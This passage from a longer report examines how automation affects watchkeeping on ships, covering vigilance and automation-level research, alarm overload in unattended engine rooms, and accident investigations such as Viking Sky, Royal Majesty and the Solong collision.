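Monitoring gets worse over time but does not become impossible. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a moving pointer for an occasional double jump, missed more of the jumps as time went on but still caught most of them. A ship's officer also has other tasks, such as taking bearings and plotting positions, that give reasons to look up, and manual operators do notice odd behaviour in whatever they check as part of their work. Software that takes over those tasks removes the reasons to look. Forcing people to stay busy is a poor substitute. Bainbridge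 remarks that operators told to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and an officer can press the reset button on a bridge watch alarm with much the same inattention.

In a separate theory, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity shrinks when mental workload falls. On this view, an officer who has had an easy night has less attention available when something goes wrong, at least at first. If capacity is fixed, however, any work the software takes over frees attention that the officer can use to keep a lookout. Much of the disagreement about whether decision support helps a watchkeeper is about which of these views is closer to the truth.

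All of this applies without automation too. A lookout watching an empty ocean from an old-fashioned bridge also has a vigilance task, and the lack of software doesn't make them any better at it.

### What the experiments found

The broadest test is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues (2014). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the automation did more of the work at a given stage or covered later stages, in a sequence that runs from gathering information to acting. The tasks included process control, air traffic control and the supervision of drones.

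For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. A tau of +1 means every step up in automation went with a higher result, −1 means every step up went with a lower one, and 0 means the results showed no consistent direction. They then averaged the taus.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
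| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was therefore associated with better results while it worked and worse results once it failed. The evidence for the benefit is stronger and more consistent than the evidence for the harm. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse performance with more automation. Situation awareness declined in five experiments, showed no effect in four and improved in two. Workload fell in six experiments but rose sharply in two. Because tau uses only rankings, these figures don't show how many more errors people made or how much longer they took.

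The harm seemed greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. On a bridge, this is the difference between a display that shows which ship poses a risk and one that also proposes a turn. Watchkeepers who choose the manoeuvre themselves have to think through the situation, which may be why they cope better when the system stops.

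That explanation is plausible, but the −0.90 is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both involved researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis. The result justifies testing the boundary on ships, but it is too weak to base a rule on.

There are other reasons for caution in applying the results at sea. All but four of the 18 experiments used students. The automation failed completely, so people had to do the whole task by hand, whereas an officer may face a system that seems to be working but has missed one boat. Onnasch and colleagues classed failure to notice such errors as a loss of situation awareness, for which their evidence was more mixed. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critic in a debate about levels of automation, doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex workplace from such experiments at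 all, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways.

One of the underlying laboratory tasks resembles collision avoidance. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) had 30 students eliminate boxes moving at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students could not eliminate every box in time and had to choose among them. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, control switched to manual three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments while the students answered questions about the situation.

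The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions but they did all the planning themselves. They dealt with fewer when it also helped generate options, as decision support does. But they missed the most boxes when they had no automation, so the apparent benefit of automation depends on the measure.

### When two watchers are no better than one

The harm from reliance is easiest to see in a small calculation. The numbers are invented. An officer working alone misses 1 hazard in 100, and a system working alone misses 1 in 50. The pair misses a hazard only if both do:

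chance that both miss = chance that the system misses × chance that the officer misses what the system has missed

Suppose the system misses 1 in 50 hazards and an officer keeping watch without it misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 1 in 50 × 1 in 100, or 1 hazard in 5,000. But if the officer has come to rely on the system and overlooks half of what it misses, together they miss 1 in 50 × 1 in 2, or 1 in 100, which is the same as the officer's miss rate without the system.

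The table varies both the reliance and the quality of the system.

| Share of the system's misses that the officer also misses | Pair's misses if the system misses 1 in 50 | Pair's misses if the system misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |

An officer who relies completely on the weaker system does twice as badly as one working alone, while an officer who relies completely on the better system does ten times as well. Endsley's conundrum can therefore be true while the ship as a whole gets safer, provided the software is good enough. Whether it is good enough depends on its miss rate in real traffic, which no theory of human attention can establish.

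Even an officer who does not rely on the system can miss the same hazards it does, because some, such as an unlit wooden boat in rain, are hard for both to detect. Suppose that officers working without the system would overlook 30 per cent of the hazards it misses. The pair would then miss about 1 hazard in 167 even if the officer did not rely on the system, and only the worsening from 1 in 167 to 1 in 100 would be due to reliance. Measuring complacency therefore requires knowing how officers do on the same hazards with the system switched off.

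The calculation covers only detection. It assumes that an officer who sees the boat will believe the sighting and handle the encounter well, but bias and lack of practice could prevent this.

### Three replies

Supporters of decision support answer that lower workload frees attention for better uses, and some evidence from aviation supports this. Bainbridge describes a simulator study in which pilots using autopilot planned in more depth during an aircraft emergency, apparently because they no longer had to fly by hand. In abnormal weather, though, they planned less, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it. Another study found manual control better for a single simple task and the autopilot better in a complex cockpit. Automation seems to help most when people are busy, which they are not on a quiet ocean watch.

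The effect of automation on awareness also depends on what people do with the attention it frees. Endsley accepts that a driver using an autopilot may sometimes be more aware than one driving by hand, because it is easier to look around, and sometimes less aware. Research on cars has not settled how often each happens. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not. On a ship, the same equipment may affect an officer's awareness differently depending on whether they use the time to scan the horizon or finish a cargo report.

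A second reply is that the theories compare the supervisor with an alert human, and an officer on watch at four in the morning may not be alert. Suppose that a tired officer misses 1 hazard in 20 and the system misses 1 in 50. Adding the system then reduces the number of missed hazards even if the officer relies on it completely. This argument is sound, and strongest on long, empty passages, but it only supports adding the system to the existing watch. It does not show that the watch can be smaller, because a ship that replaces its look-out with the system loses the person who might have caught the system's misses.

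Design can also reduce the harm. Bainbridge recommends automation that fails obviously instead of hiding a growing fault until it is beyond control. She also suggests that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Kaber and Endsley favour intermediate levels of automation that keep the person involved. The meta-analysis found no level that brought the benefits without the drawbacks, but it advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever it matters that they can take over. On a bridge, the officer could choose a manoeuvre first and have the software check it. This would keep the officer thinking and in practice, but it would save less time, and many owners are paying for the time saved.

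### Which predictions can be tested at sea

Some of these predictions are about everyday behaviour, which researchers can record on a working ship, but others are about rare failures that nobody can responsibly stage among real traffic.

| Prediction | What would test it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Officers check less as a system proves reliable | Eye tracking and logs of radar use over several months | At sea |
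| Frequent false alarms lead officers to ignore or mute them | Records of alarms and of the officers' responses | At sea |
| Detection gets worse during a quiet watch | The time officers take to report passing vessels, hour by hour | At sea, if vessels are frequent enough |
| Officers overlook more of what the system misses | Hidden faults, with a comparison group that has no system | Simulator |
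| Advice on manoeuvres harms takeovers more than better information does | The same failure with each type of support | Simulator |
| Officers lose skill with long use | Tests without the system, repeated over months or years | Ashore, with officers from ships in service |

The share of the system's misses that the officer also misses is the most important quantity and the hardest to observe in service. If both overlook a fishing boat and the ship passes it at half a mile, nobody on board records anything. Investigators could recover some of these cases from stored camera images or the other vessel's reports, but most leave no evidence unless the vessels collide.

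## The unattended engine room: sixty years of experience

The engine room is the only part of a ship where supervision has widely replaced the watch. On most modern cargo ships the engineers work by day, and at night one of them sleeps within earshot of an alarm panel. This arrangement is the obvious precedent for a smaller watch on the bridge, but there is less evidence about its safety than one would expect after sixty years of use.

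### From standing watches to day work

Until the 1960s, engineers kept watch as deck officers still do, commonly four hours on and eight off. The engineer on watch worked the throttle when the bridge signalled, read the gauges, and felt the bearings and pipes. A good engineer could hear a worn pump or smell hot oil before the gauges showed a problem.

Japanese shipbuilders began to change this with the cargo ship Kinkasan Maru, which Mitsui completed in 1961. The officer on the bridge could control the main engine directly, and the gauges were together in a control room. Nobody had to stand at the throttle, so the engineer's remaining job during a quiet passage was to look for faults, and alarms could do part of that. Owners were soon running ships with nobody in the engine room at night.

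International rules came after the practice had begun. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) defined such a space as one where alarms, controls and instruments make up for moving the watchkeeper to where he can no longer detect danger by sight, smell, touch and hearing. By that definition, an engine room also counts as unattended when the engineer is in a control room next door, unless he can see the machinery properly and someone inspects it at reasonable intervals. Binding rules came into force in September 1984 as part of SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety.

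On a typical ship today, the engineers maintain the machinery during the day. In the evening the duty engineer walks round, checks for leaks and odd noises, and switches the alarms through to his or her cabin. The engineers return to the engine room when the ship enters port, and usually at other times when the bridge may need the engine at short notice.

### What SOLAS demands before the room is empty

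Part E of SOLAS chapter II-1 sets the conditions for leaving an engine room unattended. *Essential Requirements for Unattended Machinery Space (UMS) Ship* (2024) reprints its first requirement, that the ship must be as safe in all sailing conditions, including manoeuvring, as one with people in the engine room. The regulations that follow specify the equipment needed to achieve this, and the 1971 recommendation describes much of the same equipment in detail.

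| What the watchkeeper did | What does it now |
|---|---|
| Noticed smoke or flame | Fire detectors that check themselves for faults and sound an alarm on the bridge and to an engineer |
| Saw water gathering at the bottom of the hull | Level alarms in the bilge wells, where leaks collect, and a warning if an automatic pump runs too often |
| Worked the throttle | Control of the propeller's speed and direction from the bridge, with a separate emergency stop |
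| Stopped a failing engine | Automatic shutdown for serious faults, such as loss of lubricating oil |
| Started a spare pump or generator | Automatic start of the standby machine |
| Called the other engineers | Alarms in the engineers' accommodation |

A machinery alarm sounds in the control room and in the duty engineer's cabin. If nobody attends to it within a limited time, a second alarm calls the other engineers. If a fault needs the attention of the officer of the watch, an alarm also sounds on the bridge, and IMO recommended that the officer should be able to see that somebody has accepted the alarm and is dealing with the fault. Loss of power to the alarm system must also cause an alarm, because the crew could otherwise take the silence to mean that the machinery was running normally.

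With nobody in the engine room to judge each fault, designers had to choose a safe response in advance. If the bridge's remote control fails, the engine keeps its last speed and direction until somebody takes over locally. If the lubricating oil fails, the engine stops. The 1971 recommendation also called for an override on the bridge, so that the officer, who can see hazards such as rocks, can keep a failing main engine running at the risk of ruining it when stopping would be worse.

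One of the recommendation's conditions is that the flag state should agree to an empty engine room only after the equipment has proved reliable during the ship's first period in service. Another is that the ship should carry enough people to maintain the equipment and to staff the engine room again if an essential alarm or control fails. An owner who treats the unattended engine room mainly as a way to cut crew removes the people needed for this work.

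### From the senses to trends

An ordinary alarm compares one reading with a fixed limit. Condition monitoring, the main form of decision support in the engine room, compares it with what a healthy engine would show at the same load:

deviation = measured value − value expected at that load

In an invented example, the exhaust alarm on each cylinder sounds at 450°C. At the present load a healthy cylinder should run at 350°C, and cylinder four is at 364°C. That is 86 degrees below the alarm but 14 degrees above the healthy temperature, up from five degrees three weeks ago. Fault prediction extends that trend. At three degrees a week, the deviation will reach a maintenance limit of 50 degrees in 12 weeks. If the true rate is between two and four degrees a week, it will take between nine and 18 weeks, so a single forecast date would be more precise than the data justify.

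Many ships also send these readings ashore, where specialists at the engine maker or the owner's office can compare them with those from sister engines and advise, say, a new fuel injector at the next port. The engineer's task then changes from finding a fault to judging someone else's diagnosis. Trends in the readings reveal, weeks ahead, a drift too slow for an engineer to notice by feeling a pipe. But a failing thermometer can produce the same trend as a failing injector, and the engineer usually has to go down and look, listen or swap the sensors to tell which it is. Trend monitoring also gives little or no warning of a pipe that bursts without first showing signs of wear.

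### How many alarms there are

An on-call engineer is useful only if alarms are rare enough for the engineer to act on them. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analyses engine-room alarm logs from 11 ships and a survey of 65 officers on 15 ships. The logs contain 40 million events from more than 2,000 days, according to *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) by Lloyd's Register, the classification society behind the study.

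The researchers measured the ships against IEC 62682, an alarm standard from industries such as chemicals and power. It recommends at most ten alarms in any ten minutes, with the ten most frequent alarms making up no more than 5 per cent of the total. None of the 11 ships met either target. A product tanker had 21 alarms in its worst ten minutes, and a cruise ship had 4,691. Fewer than half the ships averaged below the benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, according to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026). One large cruise ship averaged 105 an hour, though its engineers estimated 22.

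Cruise ships are an extreme case because alarms from spa pools and water treatment plants appear on the same screen as those from the engines. Five of the other ships had approval for unattended engine rooms and are the better test of the on-call arrangement.

| Ship | Nights (10pm to 6am) without an alarm | Most alarms in ten minutes | Share from the ten most frequent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger and vehicle ferry | 9% | 73 | 90% |
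| Chemical tanker | 6% | 79 | 33% |
| Vehicle and trailer ship | 17% | 282 | 17% |
| Offshore supply ship | 70% | 52 | 36% |
| Product tanker | 62% | 21 | 36% |

On the chemical tanker, about one night in 17 passed without an alarm. Across the five ships, alarms interrupted about 63 per cent of these rest periods. Before a ship may run with its engine room unattended, it has to demonstrate on sea trials that it can do so for four to six hours. In service, 38 to 84 per cent of periods of that length contained at least one alarm.

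These figures probably include nights when the engineers were up anyway because the ship was entering port. The sample was also small, at five ships, and included no container ships or bulk carriers. But the researchers picked operators with good safety records, so the rest of the fleet may well be worse.

Engineers said only about a third of their ten most typical alarms required them to do anything. During a major fault, 38 per cent always had to accept alarms without having time to read them. Bridge officers had similar complaints. "You have to decide between the alarm list and keeping the ship safe," one told the researchers. On one cruise ship, watchkeepers silenced many alarms without acknowledging them, which stopped the same alarm from sounding again if the fault returned. Parasuraman and Riley described this kind of disuse, and the crew had sensible reasons for it.

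Many unnecessary alarms can be prevented. One of the researchers spent seven days on a cruise ship working through its ten most frequent alarms with the engineers. They dealt with six, which had produced 21 per cent of all alarms over the previous six months, and the owner later removed a further 27 per cent. Some fixes were as simple as topping up a tank. Two of the alarms came from valves fitted the wrong way round, which made their controllers work in reverse. That fault would have remained if the crew had simply switched the alarms off.

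Bridges have had an international standard for managing alerts since 2010, but engine rooms have no equivalent. In January 2026, IMO was considering whether to extend the bridge standard to engine rooms. The marine engineers' institute IMarEST argued for a separate standard based on IEC 62682, because bridge and engine-room teams work so differently, according to Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards*.

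### Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all propulsion in a storm off Norway and drifted to within a ship's length of running aground, with 1,374 people on board. An engineer was on watch in the control room, so the engine room was not unattended, but the accident is still the best-documented case of how a poor alarm system affects the people who supervise machinery. This account follows the report by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA), *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024).

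Four diesel generators powered the ship, but one was out of service. Each drew lubricating oil from a tank beneath it. The oil level in the three working generators' tanks was too low, so when the ship pitched and rolled, air got into the suction pipes, the oil pressure fell and the engines shut down automatically.

The first low-level alarm of the day sounded at 05:02, nearly nine hours before the blackout, and three more had sounded by 09:04. The engineer on watch acknowledged each one and did nothing further. Each cleared within a minute and disappeared from the screen. About 200 alarms sounded during those two watches, which was not unusual. The system gave them equal priority, so an alarm for an open refrigerator door ranked the same as one for a shutdown due to lack of oil pressure.

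The engineers had good reason to distrust the oil alarms. The sensors could measure up to 15 metres of water, but the crew was using them on about half a metre of oil. That morning, the remote reading for generator four's tank was 1.9 cubic metres, while a measurement by hand gave 3.0. Crew and technicians had tried to "calibrate" the system by changing the figure for the sensor's height above the tank bottom, but this made the remote and manual readings agree only until the oil level changed.

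So the crew trusted the hand measurements, which were more accurate. But nobody had told them the minimum level, and they recorded the figures without comparing them with anything. The alarms correctly indicated that the oil was low, although the readings that triggered them were inaccurate. After the blackout, the crew pumped between 3.2 and 4.4 cubic metres of oil into each of three tanks that had held about three cubic metres each.

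Generator four's oil pressure alarm sounded at 13:37. Eight minutes later, that generator and another stopped. The engineers restarted one of them, but at 13:58 every generator was down, and about 1,000 alarms registered in the next ten seconds. It took the engineers about 14 minutes to start adding oil. To restart the generators, they then had to perform resets at the engine and in the control room in the right order, and several attempts failed because they got the order wrong. Both propulsion motors were working again 39 minutes after the blackout. The crew had practised blackouts, but never one without a standby generator. This was the kind of rare and difficult task that Bainbridge warned operators would be least ready for.

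Alarms were only part of the cause. SOLAS, which Singapore enacts through its *Merchant Shipping (Safety Convention) Regulations*, requires essential machinery to keep working while the ship rolls up to 22.5 degrees either way. Viking Sky was rolling no more than about six degrees when the first generators stopped, and the investigators found that the design of its oil tanks did not meet this requirement. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* accepts that several findings call for action but does not endorse all the report's conclusions.

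The automatic shutdowns protected the engines from running without oil, as intended, but left the ship without power near a rocky shore. The ship's managers have since introduced full blackout drills at least twice a year and a separate screen that shows only the alarms relevant to a blackout.

### Did safety hold?

There seems to be no clean comparison of accident rates with and without people in the engine room, so the evidence that safety did not decline is indirect. Regulators made unattended engine rooms a permanent arrangement after more than a decade of use and have kept it for four more decades. Ships are lost far less often than in the 1960s, but hulls, weather forecasts, navigation and safety management all improved over the same period, so the trend is weak evidence about engine rooms. Fewer people now spend their nights in a hot, noisy space where a fire or a burst pipe could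 kill them, which is a gain regardless of how the machinery performs.

Even good accident records would be hard to interpret, because crews leave the engine room in easy conditions and return for difficult ones. Suppose that serious failures happen once in 10,000 hours on the open sea and five times in 10,000 hours during manoeuvring, whether or not anyone is present. The unattended hours would then look five times safer, even though leaving the room made no difference. Newer ships are also more likely to have the equipment for unattended operation, which makes it look safer still.

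The record supports, at most, the conclusion that leaving the engine room unattended did not cause a large and obvious fall in safety. It could hide a modest rise in fires or engine damage, or a modest improvement. Judging by the alarm logs, some of the harm may have been to the engineers' sleep, which casualty statistics would capture poorly if at all.

### Why a bridge is different

Even if engine rooms had become demonstrably safer, the result would not transfer directly.

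| | Engine room | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | Mostly faults in known machines with known sensors | Anything afloat, including boats that no sensor detects |
| Other parties | Machinery does not react to the engineer's plans | Other ships manoeuvre, partly in response to one's own |
| Automatic response | Stop the machine and start the standby | No single action is safe everywhere |
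| Time to respond | Often long, because standby machines take over | Sometimes a few minutes |
| Practice | Engineers work on the same machinery by day | Officers lose practice if software handles the encounters |

An oil pressure sensor only has to detect a fall below a known limit, whereas a bridge system has to recognise hazards that nobody listed in advance and, when the hazard is another ship, predict what its crew will do. The danger can grow even while each ship follows a reasonable plan, if their systems react to each other or one officer expects the other to give way, and this has no equivalent in an engine room.

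The standard response to serious trouble in the engine room is to stop the affected machine, which usually works because a standby pump or generator can take over. The ship as a whole has no such backup. It takes a long distance to stop, and once stopped it drifts, steers badly or not at all, and may lie in the path of the vessel behind. The Viking Sky incident shows that even a shutdown that protects the engine can endanger the ship.

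Response time is the most measurable difference. Viking Sky's chief engineer reached the control room about six minutes after the call, in the middle of the day. In the crossing encounter worked through earlier, that delay roughly halved the passing distance, and an officer woken at night would need more minutes to adjust to the dark and understand the traffic. This might be acceptable on an empty ocean with good long-range detection, but it would not be in a strait.

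Bridge alarms also cluster where the officer is busiest. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues counted 163 in two hours and 41 minutes on a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, about one a minute. The officers guessed there had been 50 to 70. They coped by looking mainly out of the windows, but an officer on call in a cabin would have to rely on the alarms alone.

The unattended engine room has also always depended on someone being awake elsewhere on the ship. At night that person is the officer of the watch, who sees the engine alarms, notices if nobody responds and can decide whether to override a shutdown. A periodically unattended bridge, discussed in a later section, would remove that officer from the arrangement that made the unattended engine room acceptable.

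## What accident investigations show

Accident reports support both sides of the argument about supervision. In some accidents, the equipment went wrong without anyone noticing, and officers who trusted it sailed into danger. In others, the equipment worked, but the only person on the bridge was asleep or busy with something else, and better software might have saved the ship.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

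The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The navigator had just tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. About half an hour later he compared the satellite receiver with Loran-C, an older system that fixes a ship's position from radio stations on land, and the two positions were within about a mile of each other. Some time before one o'clock, the cable to the satellite antenna came apart. The ship ran aground the following night, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The main official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

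Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the ship's position from its last known position, the compass and the speed log. This calculation did not account for wind and current, which carried the ship steadily west. The error grew by about half a mile an hour, too slowly for anyone to feel the drift, and reached 17 miles after about 33 hours.

The receiver signalled the change with a one-second chirp, during or soon after a busy departure. It showed two codes on a small screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, in characters about one-sixth the size of the position figures. It also closed an electronic switch that could have set off a separate alarm, but nobody had connected one.

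The autopilot should have caught the fault. The receiver marked its data as invalid but still labelled them as satellite positions. The autopilot's designers expected invalid data to arrive in a different format, so the autopilot accepted the false positions and steered to keep them on the planned line. It also had an alarm that would sound if the satellite position strayed too far from its own dead-reckoned estimate. But both positions now came from the same compass and log, and the autopilot kept updating its estimate from the receiver. The two therefore matched exactly and the alarm did not sound, which corresponds in the earlier calculation to a second watcher who misses everything the first one misses.

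On the second evening the ship approached land, and the officers had several chances to notice the error.

| Time on 10 June | What happened | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 19:20 | A radar target passed to port where the chart put the "BA" buoy, which marks the start of the Boston traffic lanes. Sun glare hid it from view | Took it for the BA buoy. It was another buoy, about 15 miles away from BA |
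| From 20:30 | Look-outs reported a yellow light, then several high red lights. Radio towers on Nantucket carry such lights, which ships in the traffic lanes cannot normally see | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing more |
| 20:42 | A fishing boat radioed a "cruise boat" and later gave the ship's true position | Made no known reply |
| About 21:20 | The next buoy failed to appear | Told the master that he had seen it |
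| After 22:10 | A look-out reported blue and white water ahead | Acknowledged the report and did nothing more |
| 22:20 | The ship veered suddenly | Switched to manual steering |

In the last minutes before the ship struck the shoal at 22:25, the master switched on the second radar, set it to a 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The second officer, who had the watch, had been using a 6-mile range.

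The look-outs did their job, but the officer trusted the screens over their reports, which is automation bias in the strict sense. A second person on the bridge therefore offers some protection against faulty equipment, but only if the officer is willing to believe that person over the display.

### Why the checks failed

Lützhöft and Dekker reconstruct the voyage from the crew's side and find most of these decisions reasonable. A shorter radar range is normal practice near land because it makes nearby dangers easier to see. The radar echo of the wrong buoy coincided with the mark for the right one, so the chief officer probably thought he had confirmed the position by two independent means. The second officer got that position from a colleague with more than twenty years at sea. The master came to the bridge several times, looked at the chart and the radar map and changed nothing, which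 the officers may have taken as approval.

The crew did check the ship's position, but mostly by comparing the receiver's figure with information from the same receiver. Both the plots on the paper chart and the map on the radar screen came from it. This mistake is easier to make on a bridge with integrated instruments, because one bad input can appear in several places and look like agreement.

Checking the satellite positions against Loran-C could have exposed the error. The officers looked at the Loran-C display but plotted only satellite positions. Lützhöft and Dekker point out how hard it is to judge a distance from two rows of coordinates. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the position error, which was probably more than ten miles by then.

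An earlier repair may have made things worse. Until February, the ship's structure had sometimes blocked the antenna, which made the map jump about on the radar screen and set off an alarm, so the crew knew the position was unreliable. Moving the antenna largely fixed the problem but also removed the usual sign of trouble. Lützhöft and Dekker think this led the crew to believe that a steady map was correct. The move may also explain why the cable ran where somebody could trip over it.

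Lützhöft and Dekker are only partly fair when they accuse the NTSB of explaining the accident mainly by the officers' lack of effort. The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the officers' overreliance on automation and ends with the second officer's failure to act, but it also cites faults in the company's training and the design of the integrated bridge. None of the officers had previously served on such a bridge. They learned to use it on the job, in three weeks to a month, because the owners had not bought the manufacturer's course and no rule required them to.

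Their account is weakest on the second buoy. The second officer told the master he had seen it when he had not, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His trust in the screen explains why he was not worried, but it doesn't excuse the false report, which took away the master's best reason to look more closely.

### Mistakes about whether the autopilot is on

The Royal Majesty's officers knew that the autopilot was steering. Other crews have been wrong about even that.

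On the morning of 21 September 2015, the captain of the Norwegian ferry Godfjord believed he had switched on the autopilot and set a course, and he turned to some unfinished work orders on the chart table. For the next few minutes the ferry swung steadily to port until it ran aground. According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident* (2017), the look-out had not come up to the bridge after departure, so nobody was steering or watching where the ferry went.

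The New Zealand navy survey ship HMNZS Manawanui struck a reef off Samoa in October 2024 and later sank. The navy's court of inquiry found that the crew had left the autopilot engaged without realising it. When the ship did not respond to their steering, they blamed a thruster fault, and the ship kept going towards the reef.

The autopilot did not malfunction in either case. On Godfjord it was not in control, and on Manawanui it held the course it had been given. A glance at the mode indicator would have shown either crew whether the autopilot was in control, but people look for a mode error only once they suspect one. Godfjord's captain did not suspect one, and Manawanui's crew had already found another explanation.

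### Warnings that officers do not use

Officers can trust these systems too much, but they also leave useful functions switched off. The *MAIB Annual Report* for 2024, from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, notes that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to approaching problems. The remark draws on a joint study of how officers use ECDIS, which British and Danish accident investigators published in 2021.

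New software does not necessarily fill the gaps in human attention. ECDIS shows the ship's position moving across the chart automatically, so officers no longer have to plot it by hand, which used to make them check it regularly. The system's alerts were meant to replace that regular check, so an officer who silences them has lost one safeguard without gaining another.

False alarms are the most likely reason officers are reluctant to use these functions, judging by the engine-room logs described earlier, where crews silenced alarms because most of them required no action, but this isn't settled. MAIB intends to look into the reluctance more closely in future investigations, according to Nautilus Federation's *MAIB urges rethink on watchkeeping in 'the digital age' as collisions persist*. Better filtering should help if false alarms are the cause, but not if officers find the functions too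 awkward to set up or don't think they need them.

The grounding of the cargo ship Priscilla off Scotland in 2018 shows how several of these problems can occur together. Chan, Pazouki and Norman, in *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers*, use MAIB's investigation as an example of automation complacency, but they also list fatigue, boredom and a failure to use the aids provided. These have different remedies, since sleep helps a tired officer but doesn't give a complacent one a reason to check the equipment. An officer who ignores the aids is relying on them too little, so "complacency" alone is a poor description of what went wrong.

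### Asleep on watch

On 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran ashore near Trondheim, Norway, at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. None of the 16 crew was hurt. The second officer admitted he had fallen asleep while alone on watch, and the authorities charged him with negligent navigation (Schuler, 2025, *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home*).

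He also said that no alarm had sounded. A Norwegian inspection after the accident confirmed that the bridge watch alarm was off, according to The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025). Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off* reports that an official of the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the grounding could have been avoided with the alarm on, and that the inspectors also found shortcomings in the ship's safety management.

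The official is probably right, but it depends on the alarm's interval setting. At 16 knots, with the shortest permitted interval of three minutes, a ship travels at most nine-tenths of a mile before the alarm sounds on the bridge. With the longest, twelve minutes, it can travel more than three and a quarter miles, which may be too far in a fjord.

There was apparently no look-out on the bridge either. According to a post on a seafarers' forum, *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, the look-out went off watch at 04:20, after sunrise. This is weak evidence, but it would fit the rule that lets an officer keep a daytime look-out alone when this is safe. The rule depends on the officer being awake, which the watch alarm is meant to ensure.

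In an earlier incident, the ship did have a look-out, but the officer on watch had sent him elsewhere on the ship. *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025), a report by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes the cargo ship's voyage from Germany to England in October 2024. The chief officer had taken over the watch at midnight. Soon after five in the morning, in a traffic lane between Denmark and Sweden, the officer sent the look-out on a routine safety check, sat down and fell asleep. The ship narrowly avoided running aground.

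The case for more automation is strong when officers fall asleep on watch. An officer who is already asleep cannot become complacent about a collision warning, and a loud enough warning may wake him. Even a mediocre system would be better than no lookout at all, provided the crew had not switched it off.

### Solong and Stena Immaculate

On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong, on autopilot and making 16 knots, hit the anchored tanker Stena Immaculate off the east coast of England. The tanker was carrying more than 220,000 barrels of jet fuel. The collision started fires on both ships and killed Mark Pernia, a seaman on Solong. According to MAIB's interim report (2025), Solong was on a regular run between Rotterdam, Grangemouth and Hull. Its master, Vladimir Motin, was alone on the bridge.

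Ship Technology reported that MAIB found no dedicated look-out on either ship. The tanker's second officer had begun a 12-hour watch just before midnight, according to The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility*. The tanker's operator said the 12-hour watch complied with the rules for ships at anchor, which differ from those for ships under way.

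Experts who gave evidence at Motin's trial found no faults in Solong's navigation systems, and the ship's data recorder showed no change of course or speed before the impact, according to the Crown Prosecution Service for England and Wales. The prosecutors said the tanker had been visible on Solong's systems for more than 30 minutes and to the naked eye for 12.

The second figure is open to doubt. Visibility in the area ranged from a quarter of a mile to two miles, according to gCaptain's *Guilty verdict ends 11-month legal saga following catastrophic ship collision*. The distances and times at 16 knots are as follows.

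| Means of detecting the tanker | Distance (miles) | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Solong's electronic systems | More than 8 | More than 30 minutes |
| By eye, according to the prosecution | 3.2 | 12 minutes |
| By eye, at the best reported visibility | 2 | 7.5 minutes |
| By eye, at the worst reported visibility | 0.25 | Just under a minute |

Patchy fog can thin out locally, so the prosecution's figure may still be correct. In the worst reported visibility, however, a look-out using only his eyes would have seen the tanker too late to do much more than shout a warning. Radar would have detected it in time regardless of the fog, but nobody acted on what the instruments showed.

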